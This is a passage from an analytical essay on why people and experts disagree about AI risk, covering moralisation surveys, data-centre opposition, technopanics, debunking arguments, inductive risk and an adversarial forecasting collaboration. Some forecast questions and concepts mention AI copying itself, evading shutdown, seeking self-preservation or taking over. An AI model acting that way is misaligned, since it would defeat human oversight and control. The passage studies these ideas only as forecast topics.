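These people complained about accuracy, but their complaint rested on a flattering belief that their own morals were unusual, which can't be true of most people. Like the Brighton mothers' worries about vaccines, the complaint was about the individual case. Better average accuracy doesn't address it, but showing someone her own score and letting her judge it might.

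Effort is another quality that people value in one another. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies with 1,219 people in three countries. Participants judged someone who had used AI for a task to be less moral than someone who had done it unaided, apparently because the AI user seemed to have tried less hard. A teacher who tells pupils that chatbots are unreliable may also object to the lack of effort, and would then keep objecting even if chatbots became reliable. Evidence about error rates can't refute that objection, because it rests on a value. The objection also has hardly any bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

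### Local opposition to data centres

Most Americans in the October 2026 Ipsos poll opposed building more data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Republican and Democratic politicians both joined the opposition. Residents complained about electricity bills, water, noise, lost farmland and tax breaks for rich companies.

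Much local opposition to data centres has little to do with AI, since people also fight warehouses, wind farms and motorways near their homes. But complaints about a data centre's noise or water use can also stand in for a dislike of AI. A planning board can refuse a permit because of noise, but not because a resident thinks AI will take her son's job. Wynne found at the Windscale inquiry that people raise the objections that a procedure will accept, so a resident who dislikes AI has good reason to argue about groundwater instead.

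Some residents may oppose a data center because of electricity bills and water use, and others because of AI. If the developer offered a guarantee on bills and a cooling system that uses hardly any water, only the first group should soften its opposition. Comparing reactions to two otherwise identical data centers, one for AI and one for storing hospital records, would also distinguish the two groups.

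### Technology panics

Other writers trace fear of AI to a habit of fearing whatever is new. The psychologist Amy Orben opens *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with a paediatrician's 1941 report that more than half of the children she had studied were addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Later generations worried similarly about television, video games and smartphones. Orben describes a cycle in which a new technology spreads among children, adults grow alarmed, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they carry over little theory from the last panic, and before they have firm results, the worry moves to a newer technology.

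Orben criticises how society and science respond to these worries, but she doesn't claim that they are baseless. Slow, badly organised research could miss a real harm as easily as it could pursue an imaginary one. Adam Thierer goes further in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, attributed such panics to generational differences, nostalgia, the media's preference for bad news, intellectuals' disdain for popular culture, and the interests of groups and rival industries that gain from alarm. He wanted governments to let people experiment with new technology and to deal with harms as they appear.

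Several of these explanations fit AI fairly well. Older Germans saw somewhat more risk in AI than younger ones did, and alarm about children and chatbots resembles alarm about children and radio. But the history of panics is a poor basis for a forecast, because lists of panics tend to include technologies that turned out to be tolerable, such as the novel and the comic book, and leave out leaded petrol and asbestos, where early warnings were right. Panics over radio also came mainly from people who knew little about it. Thierer's remedy depends on the harm being small enough to correct afterwards, and the two sides dispute whether AI's harms would be.

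### What dismissal may stand in for

Researchers have studied the motives of people who worry about AI far more than the motives of those who don't, just as they neglected the people who promoted fluoride. The same tests apply to both groups. For someone who says AI is safe, one test is whether she keeps saying so when her reason for it is gone. Another is whether she moves from "it will never be that capable" to "we will be able to control it" to "another country will build it anyway", the last of which isn't a claim that AI is safe.

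Commercial interest is the most obvious motive. *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), by the risk researcher Seth Baum, warned that companies could promote doubt about dangerous AI to hold off regulation, as tobacco companies had done with lung cancer, though he presented this mostly as a possibility. By August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had pledged over $100 million to a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. The pledges show what the donors want from legislators but are much weaker evidence of what they believe, since confidence in AI may have led them to invest in it rather than the reverse.

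National rivalry gives governments a similar motive. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". A politician who thinks that falling behind China would be a disaster has a reason to hope that the danger from AI is small, and that hope can lead him to believe it. But he could also accept that AI is dangerous and judge a Chinese lead to be worse. If his estimate of the danger rose once China agreed to slow down, although the technology had not changed, that would be a sign that his low estimate had stood in for his worry about China.

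Experiments on climate change suggest that people may dismiss a risk because they dislike regulation. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave Americans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures together with different remedies. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers hardly changed. In another experiment, on crime, liberals played down a danger when the remedy conflicted with their views on guns. The samples were small, but the design comes closer than any survey to isolating the effect of disliking a remedy, since the remedy has no bearing on how much the temperature will rise. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a forecast about AI, paired with government licences for some people and private insurance for others.

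The investor Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) combines several of these motives. He invests in AI companies, opposes new restrictions, and ends by arguing that the greatest risk is a Chinese victory. He also makes two arguments unrelated to his interests: that AI is mathematics and code with no wish to kill anyone, and that the people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. The second objection is serious regardless of who makes it.

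Professional standing is harder to study because it involves no traceable payments. A researcher who has spent thirty years on AI may not want to hear that her field could be dangerous, and one who has watched past predictions of thinking machines fail may fear looking foolish. Scholars who study discrimination by algorithms compete for grants and attention with scholars who study human extinction, so each group gains if the other's subject looks unimportant. People who have built careers on warnings would lose readers and funding if the danger turned out to be minor. The next section discusses whether any of these motives makes a claim less likely to be true.

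### Are the warnings marketing?

AI companies' own warnings also attract suspicion. An article in Flux argues that the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to worry about extinction because pointing to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harm AI already does. Some critics add that a product that might end the world sounds powerful and attracts investors. Others, including Mistral, say that strict rules would hurt small competitors most.

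The accusation fits some behaviour. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes, although its chief executive had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A firm that wanted its technology to seem dangerous but did not want the obligations would have done the same. So would a firm that believed in the danger but thought, as OpenAI said, that the federal government should set the rules.

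Marketing fails as a general explanation for warnings about AI because the warnings began before today's AI companies existed. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might one day take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Many of the people who now give warnings have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks. Marketing may explain why a company repeats a warning, how loudly, and which remedy it recommends, but not where the warning came from.

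### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also charge that worry about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and a prominent role for technology executives. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

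For each supposed effect, the paper asks whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. Investment did rise, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. But companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, since those can damage their brands. Agreements that limited what OpenAI's former staff could say seem to have restricted talk of every kind of harm, which would make little sense if the company were using extinction as a diversion. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract to some extent if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down present harms.

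The charge rests on the assumption that people have a limited capacity for worry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, some read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some read about benefits. They then rated their worry about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, and people in every condition worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

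The result is credible partly because the researchers planned the analysis in advance and partly because the samples were large enough to probably detect even a small drop in concern. Hoes also showed no sympathy for worries about existential risk, which she called "sci-fi doom" in her announcement. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes that announcement and argues that worries about AI usually add to one another. That agrees with the single factor in the moralisation study and with the Extreme Alarm group of Rafe and colleagues, who were extremely worried about nearly everything.

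Reading a few headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, however, and people can easily say they are worried about two things, whereas parliamentary time and research budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented social, economic and environmental harms. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could count the hours of legislative hearings and the grants that went to each kind of harm before and after 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news. A fall in the share for present harms would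 not settle the matter, but a fall in the absolute amount while total money and time for AI were growing would be hard to explain without distraction.

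## Does a worry count for less if it stands in for another?

An investor who calls AI safe has money at stake, and a radiologist who calls it dangerous has a salary to protect. Neither motive shows whether AI is safe, though people often cite such motives as if they settled the matter. A motive can still be a reason to doubt a belief under certain conditions, which philosophers have worked out in some detail.

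### When a motive counts against a belief

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, was mainly interested in moral beliefs that people may owe to evolution. He began, though, with the general form of a debunking argument, which attacks a belief through its causes. Applied to the investor, it has three steps:

1. His wish to protect his money explains why he believes that AI is safe.
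2. That wish does not track the truth, because it would lead him to the same belief if AI were dangerous.
3. He is therefore not justified in believing that AI is safe.

Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did. Her praise is not evidence that he is admirable, but he may be. Debunking a belief removes a person's support for it, but doesn't show that the belief is false or give anyone a reason to believe the opposite.

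The first step is hard to establish, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with truth. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and that casts no doubt on relativity. For the argument to work, the motive has to produce the belief regardless of the evidence. Suppose a union organiser who fears for her members' jobs reads about hiring software and finds an audit showing that one program discriminates against women. She believes the program discriminates because of the audit, even though fear led her to look.

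Anyone who dismisses a person's claim because of that person's fear commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe it as confusing how someone discovers an idea with what justifies it. One writer has suggested that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Kahane replies that even if this were right, Marx's critics would still have to find fault with his reasons.

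Motives matter more when a claim has little other support. Anyone can repeat the audit, but a forecast that AI will or won't kill everyone within a decade rests largely on the forecaster's judgement, so it is reasonable to ask what shaped that judgement. Kahane makes much the same point about moral beliefs, which often have no other support once someone has explained away the intuitions behind them.

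Few people would say the same thing whatever the facts, so what they say is usually some evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If an investor would call it safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous, his assurance should raise her confidence that it is safe only from 50% to 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75). Suppose an engineer would risk her job by calling the system dangerous, and would do so 20% of the time if it were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe. Her warning should raise the listener's confidence that it is dangerous from 50% to 80%. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks warnings are marketing would put the 5% much higher.

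Debunking can also work against both sides of a dispute. If money explains the investor's calm and a career built on warnings explains an activist's alarm, neither has a justified belief, and averaging their views won't produce one. Kahane complains that scholars often go from making a surprising guess about someone's motives to treating the guess as fact, and then to rejecting the person's view. That warning applies to the AI dispute, where the evidence on motives mostly concerns groups and is rarely strong enough to show that a motive alone explains what any particular person believes.

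### When the other worry is the real subject

Debunking treats safety as the question and everything else as a distraction from it. Steve Rayner, an anthropologist, and Robin Cantor, an economist, thought that this got the question wrong. Rayner and Cantor (1987), in *How Fair Is Safe Enough?*, proposed the fairness hypothesis, according to which disputes over a technology turn mainly on three matters: how the people affected consent to it, who is liable if it goes wrong, and whether the institutions in charge deserve trust. Their title answers the one that Fischhoff and Slovic had used nine years earlier, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*

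Suppose two chemical plants each expose their neighbours to a one in 100,000 chance of death a year. The neighbours of one plant voted for it, and its owner has insurance that would pay their families. The other plant's owner got the permit in secret and would go bankrupt after an accident. The probability of death is the same for both plants, yet few people would call them equally acceptable.

Rayner and Cantor argued that risk in a society concerns relations between people as much as probabilities. *Fairness hypothesis and managing the risks of societal technology choices* adds that no single level of safety can satisfy a society whose members expect different things from life. Rayner and Cantor were responding to the US National Academy, which described handling risk as a two-stage process in which experts establish the facts and society then evaluates them. The Academy's view fits what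 Sheila Jasanoff, in *The Songlines of Risk*, calls the realist position, which treats risk as a tangible by-product of real events and has tended to dominate among governments and scientists.

Their own evidence was a pilot study of attitudes to new nuclear technologies, which is too little to show that fairness outweighs safety in general. The European focus groups on GM food give them better support, because participants raised much the same three issues.

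If the fairness hypothesis is right, a woman who calls AI unsafe because a handful of firms own it has a sound objection, but it is about fairness rather than safety. Ownership affects who gets a say, who bears the consequences of mistakes and whose assurances the public has to rely on. It may also affect how dangerous AI is, through competition between firms. But unfairness doesn't establish harm, because a company can unfairly impose a harmless technology. A fair process can lead to harm, as when a town votes for a technology that poisons it. Fairness also helps little with extinction, because nobody would survive to be compensated.

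### How sure is sure enough?

Another weakness of the two-stage model is in its first stage. Scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to establish a fact, and Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand far stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be, before the first atomic test, that the chain reaction would not run out of control.

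Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to do because they differ on how bad each error would be. Let *p* be the probability that an AI system is dangerous, *L* the harm of releasing it if it is, and *C* the harm of holding it back if it isn't. Holding it back is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). A regulator who thinks a disastrous release is 99 times as bad as a needless delay should hold the system back at any probability above 1%. One who thinks it is four times as bad should do so only above 20%. If both put the probability at 5%, the first should hold the system back and the second should release it.

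Critics replied that scientists need only report the 5% and can leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting 5% means accepting the hypothesis that the figure is 5%, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

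The philosopher of science Heather Douglas (not the anthropologist who wrote *Risk and Culture*) gave a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make many judgements long before they report a probability, and that the people who use the result never see those judgements. Her example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed female rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify some slides, so they decided by majority vote.

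Pathologists who count every doubtful slide as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, while those who count every one as cancer will tend to burden industry needlessly. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally keep such leanings from affecting the count, but the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed visible signs of poisoning, which could reveal the dose.

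The study was also too small to detect a 1% rise in cancer, which would amount to half a rat in each group of about 50. Scientists therefore had to judge whether the lack of a visible effect at the lowest dose meant that the dose was safe. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about a hundred times more dioxin in the environment than countries that did not. Douglas shows that honest experts could disagree about the evidence and that either choice would harm people, but she doesn't show that anyone favoured their funders.

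Tests of AI have the same gap. If a system never misbehaves in a hundred trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A failure rate that high may be acceptable in a program that recommends films but far too high in one that could break into a bank.

Values can therefore legitimately affect how much proof someone demands. A person who thinks an error would harm people who never agreed to the technology can reasonably demand more. But disliking the technology's owners doesn't justify a higher estimate of the probability of harm because, as Douglas argues, wanting something to be true is not a good reason to believe it.

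### Refusing the language of risk

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) that critics of a technology may do better not to argue about probabilities at all. He made the case in a chapter called "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", after an American folk tale in which a fox leaves a figure made of tar by the road. A rabbit takes its silence for rudeness, punches it, and gets stuck.

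Winner contrasts "hazard" and "risk" in their everyday senses. People fill in or fence off a hazard, such as an open pit beside a path to school. Calling something a risk suggests that someone accepts a chance of harm in the hope of a gain, as gamblers and investors do. Critics who adopt the word tacitly agree that the technology brings benefits they share. They then have to prove cause and effect to a scientific standard, weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it, and explain why they worry about reactors when they drive cars, all while the practice continues. Some writers then dismiss the critics' fears as phobias, a debunking argument whose first step nobody has established.

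Winner also warns critics who use a danger to raise a larger complaint. Upton Sinclair wrote dozens of books against capitalism, but the one that changed the law exposed filthy meat-packing plants. Alarm about a danger draws people who would ignore a lecture on corporate power, a tactic Winner compares to a Trojan horse. He asks whether critics must "apologize and fall silent" if the danger turns out to be smaller than they said, although their complaint about power is as strong as before. Someone who objects to AI companions for lonely children faces this problem if she rests her whole case on measurable psychological harm.

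The opposing case is that nobody can compare policies without estimating the harm each would do. Closing a nuclear plant removes one danger, but more people may die if a coal plant replaces it, and only someone who counts the deaths from both will notice. The economist Lester Thurow, whom Winner quotes and disagrees with, complained that neither side in arguments about pollution would put a value on clean air and check whether it was worth more than it cost.

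Many dangers are not obvious. Winner's example of excessive caution is a study of Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York state. Its author found signs of chromosome damage in residents but warned that he had no comparison group. In 1984 Clark Heath and colleagues published a study with one and found no significant difference between the groups. The caution was justified on that point, though it did not excuse the dumping.

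Winner makes an exception for practices whose effects are very uncertain, such as early genetic engineering with its possible accidents, where he thinks "risk" is the right word. Loss of control over AI is similarly uncertain, so critics who fear it can't avoid arguing about probabilities. His advice fits surveillance at work and discriminatory software much better, because people can describe those harms directly and object to them as unjust.

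### One resident and one data centre

According to Agre's *Sustainability and Critique*, people from industry at hearings on environmental disputes tend to talk about risk factors and costs, while residents tend to talk about past misfortunes and democracy. In an invented case, a company wants to build a data centre beside a village. A retired nurse tells the hearing that exhaust from the data centre's backup generators will damage children's lungs. Her main objection, which she mentions to friends but not to the planning board, is that the county agreed to the project before anyone in the village had heard of it.

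Neither the nurse's motive nor the company's interest shows that what they say about the exhaust is false. A safety study could test both claims. If it found that the exhaust would cause between zero and two extra asthma attacks a year, the nurse should stop saying that the centre will ruin children's lungs. If she continued, her neighbours would have good reason to discount what she says about exhaust. The study wouldn't settle her complaint about the county or whether two attacks a year are too many, and residents may doubt its findings if the company chose the researchers.

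Compensation would settle some questions about who bears the losses. The company could pay homeowners for the fall in house prices and set up a fund for medical bills, so that families wouldn't have to prove fault in court. But an opponent may see money offered after the decision as payment for silence. If she takes it and drops her opposition, having a say mattered less to her than she thought.

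A vote would answer her main objection if the county would accept a no. If the village approved the centre and she accepted the result while still disliking the building, that would be good evidence that she had mostly wanted a say. The vote wouldn't make the exhaust cleaner, so residents would need the study first. They would also have to agree on who could vote. A county of 100,000 people could easily outvote the forty households nearest the generators, and then their neighbours would be imposing the burden on them instead of a company. If the village refused, the company might build beside a poorer town where nobody gets a vote. To judge whether that would be worse, people would still need an estimate of what the exhaust does.

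## Why do informed experts still disagree about AI?

People who study AI for a living have read the research, yet their estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In a village dispute over generator exhaust, by contrast, a study would at least narrow the range of honest estimates. If experts' views on AI risk stand in for other concerns, then knowing more does little to stop people from using the risk as a proxy. If they don't, experts are the best case for the rival explanation, that people disagree about the danger itself. One group of researchers has asked opponents what would change their minds, and another has analyzed what experts say in public.

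### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents investigate their disagreement together, usually with a neutral umpire. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and they try to agree beforehand on which findings would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes it at length, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

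In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) estimated risks to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

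For the follow-up, the institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The study therefore mostly compares skilled generalists with people immersed in AI risk, and it is less informative about disputes among AI scientists.

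The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned experts from the AI company DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic put in 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual idea of existential risk because it excludes a world in which machines permanently rule billions of people.

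The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that leaves people alive. The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

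Rosenberg's team considered four explanations: the two groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or had worldviews that differed on much more than AI.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples, and that 2100 is too soon. The concerned participants gave nearly the same list when they described the sceptics' case. The sceptics correctly reported the other side's points about rapid progress and the difficulty of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

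A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case omitted the first argument on that group's own list. The argument was that survival, too, requires many things to go right, which is the exact counterpart of the sceptics' own first argument. The researchers accept that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it. Still, most participants in both groups were satisfied with their opponents' summaries, and they knew each other's reasoning far better than most opponents do.

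The evidence is weaker on whether ignorance explains disagreement in general. The institute chose sceptics who had spent months in the tournament and still gave very low estimates of the risk. More argument did not change their minds, but it might persuade a researcher who had never heard the case for concern. Such researchers are common. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

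Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. But people who find a danger implausible seldom read about it, so their lack of concern may be why they don't know the concepts. The collaboration is a better test of cause because its sceptics did study the concepts. It suggests that studying them has only a small effect on concern, at least for people who start out unconvinced. Field's experts also agreed more than the clusters imply, with 78% saying that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

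### What an answer is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked cruxes by how much learning the answer would change someone's view on average, taking into account how likely each answer was. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The team turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and put four through a more careful round of about an hour each.

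For each question, a participant gave the probability that the event would happen and her estimate of the catastrophe if it did. Her estimate if it did not happen follows from a rule of probability. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

In the researchers' example, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. For the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, to average 20%, she would have to lower her estimate to 15.7% if AI does not do this.

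The rule means that Alice's possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to her present one. If she expected the news to make her more worried on balance, she should already be more worried. She can still expect the news to change her estimate, either raising it by 8 points or lowering it by 4.3.

The researchers scored these moves on a logarithmic scale, because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The following formula reproduces their published scores, with *p* for the estimate now, *q* for the estimate after the answer, and logarithms to base 10:

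gain = *q* × log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

Alice gains 0.00797 if the event happens and 0.00266 if it doesn't. The value of the question to her is the probability-weighted average, 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale. The question is therefore worth about 2% of that, roughly the same percentage as the concerned group's best questions.

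Someone who is already nearly certain should expect her estimate to change even less. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Her current estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, and a 10% chance of reaching 1% already brings that average to 0.1%, even if every other outcome takes her to zero.

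The table gives the median forecasts for six of the questions. Before any answers, the medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens, concerned | Chance it happens, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
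| Experts accept a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. Solving alignment would nearly end the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's view, since she never thought misalignment likely to kill everyone. Several commonly debated topics made no difference to the median person in either group, including economic growth, a government requirement to test AI before release, and whether American parties divide over AI.

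With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking could be chance, and the wording of the questions was also unclear. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the results asked what evading shutdown meant. It might mean only that copies of a program restart one another, or that a program breaks into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. If a sceptic imagines the first and a concerned participant imagines the second, they are forecasting different events.

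### Why the gap survives the answer

The first question in the table was the best at bringing the groups together. Rosenberg's team illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael. Blake puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the evaluators report these abilities by 2030, Yael rises to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so the gap grows to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points.

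Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combine these into 22.2% using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 21.7 points (0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2), about one point less than before. The report gives 21.48, apparently because it applies the 5.35% improvement on its logarithmic scale to the 22.7 points. Either way, answering one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks should reduce the disagreement by about a twentieth.

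This crux closes so little of the gap because the whole expected improvement comes from the possibility that Blake's lower figure is nearer the truth. If Yael's 31.5% is used instead of the combined figure, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Two people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect that learning whether it happens will, on average, bring their estimates closer. A good crux needs people who disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what would follow if it did.

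The report invents a case of a nearly perfect crux. One person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. They will therefore agree by 2030, whether or not the growth happens. The real participants also disagreed about how much risk would follow from a given event. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold but still be 24 percentage points below the median concerned participant's.

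Some answers should even widen the gap. Riley, who is concerned, puts the probability of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, a sceptic, puts it at one in a billion. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, Riley would drop to 15%, and if they didn't, she would rise to 33.8%. Claire's estimate would stay the same either way. Claire also thinks the researchers are very unlikely to halve their estimates, which lowers the pair's combined probability of that happening to about 5%. The researchers will therefore probably not change their minds, Riley will become more worried, and the expected gap will grow from 30 percentage points to about 33.

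The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who could settle a large disagreement with one question would probably disagree less already. Answers to several questions might narrow the gap more. If each answer closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving it would take fourteen answers, and more if the answers were related, because their information would overlap. The researchers did not ask for forecasts on combinations of events, so nobody knows how participants would react to several surprises at once.

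### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation, different long-term expectations, had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically important fields of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But when asked in which year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

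The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction through AI, a fall of half or more in the human population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median forecast was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, much closer than their forecasts for 2100, which differed by more than a hundredfold.

This comparison changes both the period and the list of outcomes, so we can't tell from it alone which mattered. The researchers also asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Counting disasters that leave survivors raised the sceptics' figure tenfold, but the groups remained far apart. The longer period therefore seems to account for more of the agreement, although the 2100 question left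 out well-being.

Much of the dispute may be about speed. The sceptics expect dangerous systems to arrive later, giving society longer to prepare. This difference matters much more for deciding how much to spend on safety this year than for deciding whether the danger is real. Forecasts over a thousand years are very unreliable, however, and a figure of 30% may only mean that a cautious forecaster has no idea. Participants on both sides stressed how uncertain they were about the distant future.

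### What podcast guests disagree about

While the collaboration involved 22 people who had volunteered to explain their views, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used what experts had already said in public. The researchers had language models extract guests' arguments about AI from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features two- to three-hour interviews with scientists and technology executives. This produced 1,943 conclusions, each resting on a chain of premises that the models sorted into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

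Two models worked separately on each task, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models also filled in premises that a speaker seemed to rely on without stating, and 76% of the conclusions needed such premises. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic, leaving out pairs in which both came from the same person. This gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk, and in 82% of them nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. For those pairs, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a root if it did not depend on another contradiction.

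The researchers compared the root disagreements with the mix they would expect if every type of premise were equally open to dispute. If 28.6% of the premises are causal claims, 28.6% of the root disagreements should be about causes. The table shows the actual share for each type, with the expected share in brackets.

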